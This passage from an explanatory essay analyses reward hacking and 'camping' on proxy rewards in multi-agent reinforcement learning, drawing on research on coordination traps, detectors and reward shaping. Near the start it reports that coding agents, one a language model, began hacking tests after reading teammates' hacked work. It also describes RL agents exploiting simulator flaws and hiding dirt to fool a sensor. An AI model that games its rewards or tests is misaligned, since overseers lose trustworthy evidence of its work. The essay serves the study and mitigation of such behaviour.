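But the reply doesn't explain everything, because separate learners have to find a way to recognise or signal to each other before they can collude, and a single controller doesn't. In the maze experiments, the level designer had no opportunity to treat the agents differently, although its reward would have favoured doing so. Even with the same reward, whether this kind of camp forms can therefore depend on what the agents can find out about each other.

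The reply doesn't cover the protagonist either. The protagonist loses 10 points in every round of sabotage, the worst arrangement for it, but it can't learn its way out because its task is impossible. The argument for treating a team as one decision-maker requires all members to have the same reward, and the protagonist's reward is the exact opposite of the other two learners'.

The coding agents are even harder to describe as one optimiser. The agents that read others' work shared no reward with the agent that wrote it, and nobody trained the readers during the experiment. When Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro only genuine solutions to read, they saw no hacks, so a test of that model by itself would have found none. It started hacking when its teammates' work contained hacks, including hacks from a much smaller model.

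## Is a group harder to move off a camp than a single agent?

A group is harder to move off a camp than a single agent if its members must coordinate to leave, and easier to move if they must coordinate to stay. The difference depends heavily on the group's size, as two small calculations show.

### When leaving takes everyone

Suppose camping pays each agent 4 points a round, whatever the others do. The task pays each agent 10, but only if all n agents attempt it in the same round, and an agent that attempts it without the full group gets nothing. If each of the others joins in with probability p, attempting the task is worth 10 × pⁿ⁻¹ on average. That beats camping only when

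pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.4.

A single agent doesn't need anyone else to join, so it prefers the task as soon as it has tried it. In a group of two, an agent prefers the task only if the other joins with a probability above 0.40. That threshold rises to 0.80 for each of the other agents in a group of five, and to 0.90 in a group of ten.

Learners don't start out that reliable. If they begin by choosing between the camp and the task at random, p is 0.5. For two agents the task is then worth 5 points, so both learn to attempt it. For three agents it is worth only 2.5, so they learn to camp. As they do, p falls and the task becomes worth even less.

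A large group can also drift back to camping after it has learned the task. Suppose each of ten agents strays from the task in 10 percent of rounds because it is still exploring. The chance that the other nine all do the task is 0.9⁹, or 39 percent, so an agent that does the task earns 3.9 points on average, slightly less than it would earn by camping.

A central controller that chooses for all ten agents avoids the problem, because it compares group totals of 100 and 40 points. Leaving is hard here because of the number of separate decision-makers, regardless of how many bodies they control.

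### When staying takes everyone

Suppose the camp yields reward only while every agent holds back, and each agent independently lapses with probability 0.05 per cycle. The probability that none of the n agents lapses in a given cycle is 0.95ⁿ, so the camp lasts 1/(1 − 0.95ⁿ) cycles on average, counting the one in which it breaks.

| Number of agents | How likely each other agent must be to join before leaving pays | Average life of a camp that needs everyone's restraint |
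|---|---|---|
| 1 | No others needed | 20 cycles |
| 2 | 0.40 | 10.3 cycles |
| 5 | 0.80 | 4.4 cycles |
| 10 | 0.90 | 2.5 cycles |

Shield farming in StarCraft resembles this second case, because one agent that keeps firing can stop it. But the calculation probably overstates how fragile the farming is. If a stray shot only delays the shields' regeneration, the team loses part of a cycle and can then resume farming. Training will also make lapses rarer if farming earns more reward than winning, and five agents that each lapse 1 percent of the time keep a camp going for about as long as one agent that lapses 5 percent of the time. This kind of group camp is fragile mainly while the agents are still exploring.

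### The climbing game

The first calculation has a well-known counterpart in research on cooperative learning. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) had two agents, A and B, play the *climbing game* repeatedly. Each agent picks one of three actions without knowing the other's choice, and both receive the same reward.

| | A plays 1 | A plays 2 | A plays 3 | B's average if A plays at random |
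|---|---|---|---|---|
| B plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| B plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| B plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |

The best result is 11, when both agents play action 1. But early in training each agent's partner acts more or less at random, and action 1 then averages −6.3. Action 3 has the best average for both agents (1.7 for B and 3.7 for A), so both start by playing it and earn 5.

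From there they improve one agent at a time. While A stays on action 3, B finds that action 2 earns 6. Then A finds that switching to action 2 as well earns 7. In Claus and Boutilier's experiment, the agents followed this path and stayed at 7. To get from 7 to 11, both agents would have to switch to action 1 at the same time, because if only one switches, both lose 30 points. If the partner plays only action 1 or action 2, an agent does better on average by switching to action 1 only when the partner is at least 47 percent likely to play it too.

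Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents settle on actions that do fairly well with many partners instead of the actions that would do best with the right one.

The reward in the climbing game is correct, since it gives the most points to the outcome the designers want, but the agents still settle on a lower-scoring one. Strictly speaking, they aren't camping on a proxy, because the reward and the intended task agree. To an observer, though, they would look much like a group that is, because they keep collecting a modest reward and never do what they were built to do. A team stuck in a poor configuration is therefore not enough to conclude that someone wrote the wrong reward.

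A single agent choosing both actions would avoid this trap, because it would try all nine combinations and then keep playing the one with the reward of 11. The trap exists only because two learners each choose one of the actions, though single agents can get stuck in other local optima.

### Knowing about the better option

Claus and Boutilier found that seeing a partner's actions helped agents escape only slightly. They compared *independent learners*, which learn a value for each of their own actions, with *joint-action learners*, which observe the partner's actions and learn a value for every combination.

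The reason is clearest in another of their games, where two combinations of actions give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the agents are penalized if they aim for different 10s. With a penalty of 100, they almost always settle on the safe combination. Joint-action learners may have accurate values for the whole table by then, including the 10s, but each one picks the best reply to what its partner has usually done. Its partner has usually played safe, so it plays safe too.

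Claus and Boutilier prove that, under certain conditions, both kinds of learner will reach an equilibrium, but not that it will be a good one. One of the conditions is that exploration fades over time, so the chance of leaving an equilibrium fades as well.

Optimistic exploration, which rates an action by the best result it could have with a cooperative partner, worked better. Unlimited optimism did badly because the agents could not settle on the same combination when two were equally good. When the agents also considered how likely the partner was to match their choice, they reached 10 every time.

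### Lenient learners

Another approach is to change how agents learn from bad rewards. A *lenient* learner mostly ignores disappointing rewards early in training, since they often come from a partner's random exploration. It gradually counts more of them until it averages all its rewards, like an ordinary learner. According to *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the idea comes from evolutionary computing.

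In *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, Wei and Luke (2016) ran several methods 10,000 times each on the climbing game. They also tried a version with random rewards that kept each combination's average reward the same. They tuned each method's settings separately for each version. The table shows how many runs ended with the best combination.

| Type of independent learner | Fixed rewards | Random rewards |
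|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, which averages all results | 1,661 | 1,763 |
| Distributed Q-learning, which updates only on better results | 10,000 | 3,874 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning, which learns more slowly from bad results | 10,000 | 2,558 |
| Lenient learning | 9,999 | 9,016 |

With fixed rewards, changing only the learning rule cut the share of trapped pairs from five in six to almost none, without changing the reward or putting a controller in charge. With random rewards, the most optimistic methods overvalued actions that had produced lucky results. The lenient learners did much better because their optimism fades.

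Exploration can still undo a good outcome. In one run with random rewards, a pair of lenient agents came to favour the best combination by about round 2,000, but they kept trying other actions and abandoned it around round 2,500. They ended up on action 3, where learners in this game usually begin. Wei and Luke reduced the problem by making each agent stop exploring after a certain point. They also note that the chance that every agent in a group sticks to its best-known action shrinks exponentially as the group grows.

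Newer learning algorithms can also settle on an inferior combination of actions. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports average returns of 175, 175, 150 and 275 for four methods on a repeated climbing game. These totals match 25 rounds at 7, 7, 6 and 11 points per round, so only the paper's own method, which adds optimism to a standard algorithm, found the best combination.

### Central training

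If separate decisions cause the trap, central control seems like the obvious solution. *Analysing Factorizations of Action-Value Networks for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) tested it on a climbing game for n agents with three actions each. The reward is n if all agents choose the first action, 0 if only some do, and n/2 if none do.

In this game, the trap gets worse with every extra agent. When the other agents act at random, the first action earns n × (1/3)ⁿ⁻¹ on average, while each of the two safe actions earns (n/2) × (2/3)ⁿ⁻¹. The safe actions therefore look 2ⁿ⁻² times as good as the first. This ratio is 1 for two agents, 8 for five and 256 for ten.

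A single learner that assigned a value to every joint action should not have had this problem, but it failed to learn the correct values in the training time available. The paper attributes this failure to the number of joint actions, which is 3ⁿ for n agents, or 59,049 for ten.

QMIX avoids that search by splitting the team's value among the agents, but it cannot represent the kind of situation in which relative overgeneralisation arises. In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), eight agents hunt prey that takes at least two of them to capture, and an agent that tries alone receives a penalty. With no penalty, every method did well. As the penalty rose towards 5 points, existing methods learned to avoid capturing altogether and their return fell to about zero. Weighted QMIX, a variant designed to cope better with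 such cases, did adequately only with moderate penalties. The paper's own method did best at every penalty level.

The hunters that gave up earned almost nothing, so they were not camping. But if they had received a small, steady reward for, say, staying near the prey, they would probably have settled for that.

Changing the reward for part of the training can also help. Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found that relative overgeneralisation affects both learners that estimate the value of actions and learners that adjust a policy directly. They first trained teams on versions of the task with an altered reward, then transferred what the agents had learned to the original task. This helped three algorithms, including QMIX, overcome severe cases of the problem.

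### Opponents with a reason to break up the camp

Competition might move a group off a camp it can't leave on its own, because an opponent can earn reward by breaking up the camp. The best evidence comes from *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), which used a game of hide-and-seek to test whether competition would teach agents to use tools.

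Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated space with boxes and ramps that they could move and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained 1 point if no seeker could see any of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and neither team gained or lost points.

In early versions the space had no edges. Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and always won. This was close to camping because the hiders, though they covered a lot of ground, stayed in much the same arrangement relative to the seekers and did none of the building the researchers hoped for. One could object that they were in fact hiding, so the reward measured the stated task correctly. Dharna and colleagues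 class the case mainly as a flaw in the environment.

The seekers lost a point for every step of this, so they had as much reason to end it as the hiders had to continue, but they couldn't catch hiders who had a head start and unlimited room. The researchers ended it by enclosing the space and adding a 10-point penalty for going too far outside.

Inside the enclosed space, competition worked much better. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build forts out of boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in using ramps. The hiders responded within 10 million episodes by locking the ramps far from their forts. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort. The hiders then learned to lock the boxes too.

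Building a fort is the kind of strategy the researchers wanted, so sitting in one isn't camping on a proxy. But the example shows that opponents can dislodge a group from a profitable position, and that this can take a long time. After 90 million episodes of training, the forts still looked secure.

The forts differed from the endless running in that the enclosed space contained something the seekers could use. Sometimes the hiders removed it. Dharna and colleagues quote the original team's account of hiders exploiting a physics flaw to push a ramp through the corner of the play area, out of the seekers' reach. In another version of the game, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Three hiders learned to push the two seekers into a corner while the seekers were still unable to move, and to shut them in with boxes. The seekers would have earned 3 points for each piece of food, but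 they couldn't act on that incentive while trapped.

Having opponents also did not solve every coordination problem within a team. In another variant, three hiders could earn extra reward from food that kept reappearing at random spots in a central square. To be sure of getting it, they needed a fort around the whole square. They learned to build one when the square's sides were a sixth of the length of the play area, but needed three times as much training when the sides were a fifth. At a quarter, they built only a small fort and ignored the food. Nobody tested whether a single controller would have done better, and the larger fort may simply have been too hard to build.

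### One hider or several?

Baker and colleagues also come closest to comparing one agent with several. They trained agents in versions of the game with more or less variety and counted how many of the six stages of strategy appeared.

| Agents on each side | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | Random | 6 |
| 1 | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | None | 4 |
| 1 | None | 2 |

Team size made no difference in games with walls. In games without walls, hiders playing one-against-one never got past running away and using boxes as moving shields, while larger teams went on to build forts and defend them against ramps. At first sight, the groups were easier to move off the simple strategy.

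The scoring rule may explain this, because a team scores only when all its hiders are out of sight. If a running hider stays hidden 80 percent of the time, it earns an average of 0.6 points per step alone. Three such hiders are all hidden only 51 percent of the time, so they earn about 0.02. A fort can hide all three at once. As in the calculation about restraint, a strategy that works for one agent fails when every member of a group has to succeed at it separately.

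This explanation is untested. Baker and colleagues instead think variety in training, including in team size, helps agents discover new strategies. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the number of seekers changed along with the number of hiders. It also used the same reward in every version and was not designed to study a faulty reward.

### An experiment that would settle the question

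No published experiment seems to compare one agent with several under the same faulty reward, with everything else held equal. A comparison of controllers in StarCraft would help, but shield farming mainly tests the case where staying at the camp takes coordination. A small artificial game could test both cases.

Suppose there are five units, and in each round each unit either camps or works on the task. The proxy pays a unit 4 for camping. Researchers would vary two things: whether the task or the camp needs all five units at once, and whether the proxy pays 10 or only 3 for the task. They would give each version to a central controller that chooses for all five units, and to five separate learners. If the separate learners are ordinary ones that start at random, the calculations above suggest these results:

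| What needs all five units | Proxy pays 10 for the task | Proxy pays 3 for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The task | The controller does the task, but the separate learners camp | Both camp |
| The camp | Both do the task | The controller camps, but the separate learners do the task |

When the task needs everyone and pays 10, a separate learner whose partners choose at random expects only 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6 points, from attempting it, so it camps. If instead the camp needs everyone and the task pays 3, the learner expects only 0.25 points from camping, so it does the task. The group then does what the designers want because it coordinates too poorly to exploit their mistake.

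If the controller and the separate learners behaved alike in all four versions, that would be strong evidence that a team camps just as one agent does. If they differed only in the two predicted places, the need for coordination would explain the difference.

The comparison would need some care:

- The researchers should match the amount of exploration. If a controller strays in 5 percent of rounds and each of five learners also strays in 5 percent, at least one of the learners strays in 23 percent. Setting each learner's rate to about 1 percent would show whether groups really behave differently or are just noisier.
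- Some runs should start with agents that already camp, because getting a group to leave is a different problem from stopping it from settling there.
- The researchers should count completed tasks and rounds spent in the camp, as well as reward. Baker and colleagues warn that when several agents learn together, reward alone may not show whether they are improving or have stalled.

Further runs should use lenient learners. Where the task needs every agent and gives a reward of 10, leniency should help the group leave the camp. Where the camp needs every agent and the task gives a reward of only 3, leniency should make leaving harder, because agents that overlook their partners' early lapses are more likely to learn to camp together.

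## Do the same tests and remedies work for one agent and for many?

Researchers who build an artificial game like the one above know where an agent can camp. In an ordinary training run, nobody has identified that place in advance, and a camping agent's reward curve can look just like that of an agent that is learning well.

### Four signs of a camp

The most useful sign is a reward that keeps rising while a separate measure of progress stays flat. NetHack researchers, for example, now report the dungeon level as well as the score. Such a measure helps only if it isn't used in training. If it stays flat, the agent isn't doing the task, but the reason is still unclear, because an agent that is collecting shaping rewards on the way to learning a hard task produces the same two curves for a while.

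It is easier to check whether the return exceeds the maximum the designers calculated, because this requires no measure of the task. But a higher return can have causes other than camping, as the scores above 20 in StarCraft showed, and the check misses camping that earns no more than the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, for example, stepping back and forth has the same maximum return as doing laps.

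Camping also concentrates an agent's visits on a few states. One way to measure this is the effective number of states,

N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where each p is the share of its steps that the agent spends in one state. An agent that divides its time equally among 50 states has N = 50. Take the earlier example of an agent that spends 300 steps reaching its camp and the other 4,200 steps there. If it passes through 300 different states on the way and then circles among 10, it has visited 310 states, but N is only 11.5. Some tasks keep an agent in a few states anyway, so the figure means little without the N of a person or program that does the task properly.

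The last sign of camping is that the score collapses when someone removes the repeatable source of reward. If the targets in the lagoon stopped coming back, a racing boat would lose a few points and still finish, while a circling boat would hit each target once and then stop scoring. The test has to remove the targets themselves, because a trained policy acts on what it observes, and it usually doesn't observe the reward. If the targets kept coming back but no longer earned points, the boat would keep circling until it had further training. A collapse doesn't prove camping, because the real task may also depend on the source. For example, a Minecraft player needs trees to make tools, so removing the trees would stop even a player who was trying to do the task.

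### How well automatic detection works

In *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) tried to automate this kind of check. They ran five learning algorithms in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated walking robots and small grids, and collected 15,247 episodes. Three experts labelled 2,156 of these and found reward hacking in 21.3 percent.

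Six detectors then checked for different kinds of hacking. One compares an episode's ratio of proxy to true reward with the ratio in normal episodes. Another flags scores far outside the usual range, which is close to checking for an impossible return. A third learns which action normally follows the previous two actions and flags episodes whose actions are hard to predict.

On the labelled episodes, the combined detectors caught 81.7 percent of the hacks (recall), and 78.4 percent of their alarms were correct (precision). The best general-purpose method for spotting anomalies caught 67.1 percent of the hacks, and 72.4 percent of its alarms were correct.

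These figures imply that the detectors flag about 6 percent of honest episodes, so a larger share of their alarms would be false where hacking is rare. If 1 percent of episodes contained hacking, 10,000 episodes would produce about 82 correct alarms and 600 false ones, and only about one alarm in eight would be right.

The detectors are also poorly suited to some cases of camping. The one that looks for unpredictable actions could miss an agent that repeats one short loop, because its actions are very predictable. The one that compares the two rewards needs a measure of the true objective, which designers often lack. It is also unclear how long the runs were. Shihab and colleagues say that hacking usually emerged between episodes 200 and 800, but if every algorithm ran in every environment with the 10 random seeds that the paper mentions, there were only about 20 episodes per run. Those episodes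 may be a sample from longer runs.

The 2026 revision of the paper, now called *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, adds a method called the Evaluator Stress Test that is not in the 2025 version. The precision and recall above therefore describe detectors that only watch an agent. They don't measure how well it works to change something, such as removing the boat's targets, and see whether the score stays high.

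### Joint logs and substitutions

Shihab and colleagues say they add "coordination indicators" for environments with several agents, but they describe none of their 15 environments as multi-agent and give no separate results for teams. Teams need at least one extra kind of record, because camping may not show up in the individual agents' logs.

Suppose two agents walk round a ring of 20 squares and stay exactly opposite each other because the proxy rewards it. Each agent visits all 20 squares equally often, so its own log looks like an ordinary patrol with N = 20. Two agents patrolling independently would spread their time over 20 × 20 = 400 joint configurations, but these two use only 20. The difference shows up only in a log that records both agents' positions at each step.

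With larger teams, exact positions stop being useful for detecting camping. Ten agents on 20 squares have about 10 trillion joint configurations, so a game of a few thousand steps may never repeat one, even if the team is camping. It would be better to record relations, such as how far apart the agents are or who is holding an object. Such a log would have shown the hiders who ran away forever behind a wall.

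The other test for teams is to replace one member with an agent that does the task. This can show which member keeps the team camping on the proxy reward. Hu and colleagues did something similar when they replaced a cheating planner with an ordinary one, and the coders almost stopped hacking.

The result is harder to interpret when replacing one member changes nothing. A single newcomer should break a camp that depends on every agent's restraint, but not a camp that the agents can only leave together. The researchers would have to replace several members at once to find out whether the group prefers the camp or is only stuck there.

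### Paying only once

When designers know where the repeatable reward comes from, the simplest remedy is to give it only once. Mirchandani and colleagues did this with their bonuses for useful steps. DeepMind's work on street navigation rewarded an agent only once for each node in the street network, and only when the node was nearer the goal. Without the second condition, an agent could tour the whole city and collect a reward at every node.

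Some tasks are supposed to repeat. A robot on patrol should earn something on every round, and a permanent cap would give it no reason to start a second round, so the cap has to reset after each one. CyclER, a training method for tasks with recurring goals, uses shaping rewards of roughly this kind.

One drawback of caps is that they make the reward depend on history. A junction gives a reward only on the first visit, so an agent can predict its reward only if it knows where it has already been. With 20 junctions, there are about a million possible sets of visited junctions. Another drawback is that a cap limits only the total. If there are 40 bonuses of 1 point each and finishing earns 10 points, an agent with little time may still score higher by collecting bonuses.

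With several agents, the designers must also decide whether to limit a checkpoint's reward per agent or for the whole team. Suppose a checkpoint gives 2 points once to each of 10 agents. The team can collect 20 points by sending every agent to the nearest checkpoint. A limit for the whole team would reduce this to 2 points, but an agent might then reach a checkpoint that a teammate has already used and get nothing, with no way to tell why. The team would need a shared record of the checkpoints it has used.

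### Paying for the difference

A reward can also add up to zero around every loop without keeping any record. A robot that gets 1 point for each step towards a goal and nothing for a step away can average 0.5 points per step by going back and forth. As with the bicycle, subtracting 1 point for each step away removes the gain.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell turned this idea into a general rule in 1999. The designers give every state s a number φ(s), called its *potential*, which should be higher for states that are closer to success. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns a shaping reward of

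F = γφ(s′) − φ(s),

as Osei (2026) writes it in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. Adding up the discounted shaping rewards over T steps gives

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + γ²[γφ(s₃) − φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀφ(s_T) − φ(s₀).

The intermediate terms cancel. If the episode never ends and γ is below 1, the last potential also shrinks to zero, so the total is −φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. This holds for any potential, although a badly chosen one may slow learning.

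### Why only differences are neutral

Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *ViStep-RL*, prove a converse for the case without discounting. They train agents to work through a series of images, gather evidence with tools and store it for later. Progress is the share of subgoals for which the agent holds valid evidence. They prove that a reward F(x, y) for moving from progress x to progress y adds up to zero around every loop only if it has the form h(y) − h(x) for some function h.

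The proof needs only three loops. Define h(x) as F(0, x), the reward for going from no progress to x.

1. Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
2. Going from 0 to x and back is a loop, so F(x, 0) = −h(x).
3. Going from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0 is a loop, so h(x) + F(x, y) − h(y) = 0.

The last line rearranges to F(x, y) = h(y) − h(x). The theorem covers only rewards determined by progress before and after a step. A one-time bonus also depends on history, so it can stop endless loops without having this form.

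Chen and colleagues also show that rewarding an agent's current level of progress at every step can give it an incentive to camp on unfinished work. Suppose a task has five equal subgoals, the last of which is to give the answer, and the agent has 32 steps. An agent that gathers all the evidence in the first step and never answers earns 0.8 × 32 = 25.6 points, while one that advances steadily and answers on the last step earns only 16.5. If the reward is instead for changes in progress, the agent that never answers earns 0.8 and the one that finishes earns 1.

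They compared the two rewards by training a model with 3 billion parameters and testing it on 500 episodes. The model reached full completion in 25.8 percent of episodes when rewarded for changes in progress, and in 22.6 percent when rewarded for its current level of progress at every step (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 1.0 to 5.6 points). With no progress reward, it reached full completion in 23.8 percent, so rewarding the current level may have been worse than not rewarding progress.

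The gain is modest, and Chen and colleagues don't report whether the agents that did worse were stalling. On a looser measure, the share of subgoals completed, the model with no progress reward did best, at 54.1 percent, compared with 51.8 percent for the model rewarded for changes in progress. The theorem ensures that an agent earns no extra reward by looping, but the agent still has to learn the task.

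Rewarding changes in progress has another advantage when the measure of progress is faulty. Suppose a checker gives an agent 0.2 too much credit throughout a 32-step episode. A reward for the current level adds that error at every step, for a total of 6.4 undeserved points. A reward for changes adds at most 0.2 in total, when the error first appears.

### Discounting and the end of the episode

The γ in the shaping formula is easy to leave out. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the designers use the plain difference, φ(s′) − φ(s), as the shaping reward. An agent that reaches a state with potential 50 gains 50 points on arrival and loses them when it leaves. Later losses are discounted more, so the agent benefits from delaying its departure. The effect on its return is the same as a reward of (1 − γ) × 50 = 0.5 points for every step it stays. This matters if the agent has to pass through states with lower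 potential to finish the task, for example by walking away from a goal to fetch a key.

The correct formula cancels this advantage, though it can make a log of rewards look strange. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, an agent that stands still 50 steps away earns 0.99 × (−50) + 50 = 0.5 points per step, apparently for doing nothing. But its total shaping reward over the whole future is the same as for any other behaviour, so it gains nothing by standing still.

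This depends on how the episode ends. If it stops after T steps, γᵀφ(s_T) remains in the total, and that term depends on where the agent finished. The usual solution is to set the potential to 0 in whatever state ends the episode, whether by success, failure or a time limit.

### Two robots and a parcel

Suppose two robots stand side by side in a corridor, and the one at the back holds a parcel 20 squares from a depot. To encourage teamwork, the designers give each robot 1 point per handover. A handover takes one step and moves the parcel one square. Delivery earns each robot 10 points and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 100 steps. Rewards are not discounted.

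If the robots pass the parcel back and forth the whole time, each earns 100 points. Delivering it straight away, with one handover on the way, earns each robot 11, and passing it for 80 steps before delivering it earns 90. Camping is therefore the best joint policy. It is also an equilibrium, because a robot that keeps the parcel and carries it to the depot gets 10 points or a little more. A lone robot could not earn points by passing the parcel, but a central controller moving both robots would also camp.

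If a potential equal to minus the parcel's distance from the depot replaces the handover points, passing the parcel toward the depot earns 1 point and passing it back loses 1.

| Behaviour | Points for handovers | Potential, with no correction at the end | Potential set to 0 at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the parcel for 100 steps | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Deliver it at once | 11 | 30 | 30 |

With the correction, both behaviours get 20 points of shaping, so their totals differ only by the 10 points for delivery. Without it, the robots would also earn 19 points for leaving the parcel one square short of the depot. That is less than they would earn for delivering it, but more than the original task gives for an undelivered parcel.

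With two robots, unlike with a single agent, the designer has to decide how to assign the shaping reward between them. If each robot receives it only for its own moves, then over 100 passes the robot at the back earns 50 points for passing the parcel forward and the robot at the front loses 50 for passing it back. The total is still zero, but the robot at the back gains from the loop and will try to keep it going. To avoid this, each robot has to receive the full change in potential at every step, including changes that its partner causes.

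Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2011 that shaping of this kind preserves the equilibria of a game with several agents. Because of the same cancellation, an agent's total shaping reward depends only on the starting state, whatever the others do, so the agent gains or loses exactly as much by switching policies as it would without shaping. This holds even if the agents have different potentials.

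Under this guarantee, potential-based shaping can't create a camp like the parcel passing, but it also can't remove one that was already an equilibrium of the original game. For the two agents that have to lift a crate together, standing by the wall remains an equilibrium under any potential. We also can't use the guarantee to predict which equilibrium the agents will learn. Shaping changes what they try early on, which could steer them to a better or worse one.

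This approach looks like it could remove the shield-farming camp in StarCraft. If the potential were the negative of the enemies' remaining health and shields, a team would lose 50 points as an enemy recovered 50 points of shields, and could regain them only by shooting again. The bonuses for kills and for winning would not change.

### Penalising a known exploit

Rewarding differences in a potential doesn't help if the potential measures the wrong thing. Osei demonstrates this with a cleaning robot on a grid of 25 squares, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug. It earns a reward when the number of squares that look clean to a cheap sensor goes up, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. Hiding the dirt is reward hacking but not camping, because the robot can't keep covering the same square.

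A robot trained on the sensor alone delivered no dirt but ended with 23 of a possible 24 clean-looking squares. Osei then deducted 2 points each time the robot covered dirt, and also if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. A robot trained with these deductions also reached 23, covered no dirt, and delivered two of the four units.

In this grid, the gain on the sensor always equals the number of deliveries plus the number of penalised events, so the two kinds of penalised event account for the whole gap between the proxy and the task. If the designers limited every episode to K such events, deliveries would be at least the sensor's gain minus K. Osei proves this but didn't train a robot under a hard limit.

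The experiment is weaker evidence than the proof. It used one layout, with results from one final run for each robot. The penalised robot also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500 and learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, newer experience overwrote the demonstrations and the robot's deliveries fell back towards the baseline, so the penalty alone may not have been enough.

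Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. Osei says the penalised robot abandoned no dirt, but a total of one penalised event with no covering means it must have finished with dirt still on board. The grid starts with 20 clean-looking squares, so the baseline robot's gain of 2 should have given a final reading of 22, not 23.

The approach works only if the designers know the exploits and can detect them. For a camp, they must know where it is. With several robots, the size of the penalty matters too. Suppose three robots each receive 1 point when a square looks clean, and only the robot that covered the dirt there receives the 2-point penalty. That robot loses 1 point, so it has no reason to cover dirt. But the team gains 3 − 2 = 1 point, so a central controller that adds up the rewards would still cover it. If every robot received the penalty, the team would lose points too.

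### Preparing for the worst reward

Designers who don't know how their proxy will fail can train the agent to do reasonably well even if the proxy fails badly. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a *reference policy* whose behaviour is known. They assume the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the states and actions this policy visits. The agent then maximises its return under the worst reward function that fits this assumption.

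After rescaling the proxy so that it has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the agent's objective becomes

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

P is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its visits depart from the reference policy's. χ² is 1 less than the sum, over all states, of the new policy's squared share of visits divided by the reference policy's share. It is 0 for the reference policy itself.

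An invented example shows how this could discourage camping. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for each step spent either in a camp or on the task, and nothing for other steps. The reference policy spends 2 percent of its time in the camp and 8 percent on the task, and r is 0.7.

| Policy | Time in camp | Time on task | Time elsewhere | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2% | 8% | 90% | 0 |
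| Camping | 90% | 0% | 10% | −2.2 |
| Doing the task | 0% | 90% | 10% | 0.85 |

The two new policies earn the same proxy reward, but the camping policy differs more from the reference policy. If the reference policy had spent 8 percent of its time in the camp and 2 percent on the task, the last two scores would swap and the agent would prefer to camp. Which policy the method favors therefore depends on how the reference policy behaves.

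Liu and colleagues tested it in five environments, with five random seeds each. One was the traffic task in which Pan and colleagues' larger networks stopped their cars before merging. The method had higher worst-case returns than ORPO, an earlier method that also penalises departures from a reference policy, and its true rewards remained competitive.

However, the guarantee covers only the places the reference policy visits, and an agent might find a camp outside them. Some trained policies did go outside them. Liu and colleagues left those trajectories out of the worst-case returns and reported separately how often the policies went there. They also say there is no principled way to choose r. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values of r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood-sugar management.

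The method also takes more computation to train. It has to estimate how often the new policy visits each state compared with the reference policy, and Liu and colleagues used many more updates to train the network that makes this estimate than ORPO does. Their error bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many samples.

For a team, the comparison would have to use joint visits. If the reference pair patrols independently, each of the two agents that stay opposite each other on the ring still visits every square as often as its reference counterpart, so its own χ² is 0 and it receives no penalty. Across joint configurations, however, χ² is 400/20 − 1 = 19. Joint visits become harder to estimate with each added agent.

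### Which results cover teams

Shihab, Chen, Osei, Liu and their colleagues report no experimental results for agents that learn separately. The closest experiment is the traffic task, which has several cars but a single controller. Devlin and Kudenko's theorem covers separate learners, but it concerns the game's equilibria, not whether the agents will learn a good one. The remedies with direct evidence from teams are narrower, such as the boundary that stopped the hiders from running forever and the code review that caught many of the coding agents' hacks.
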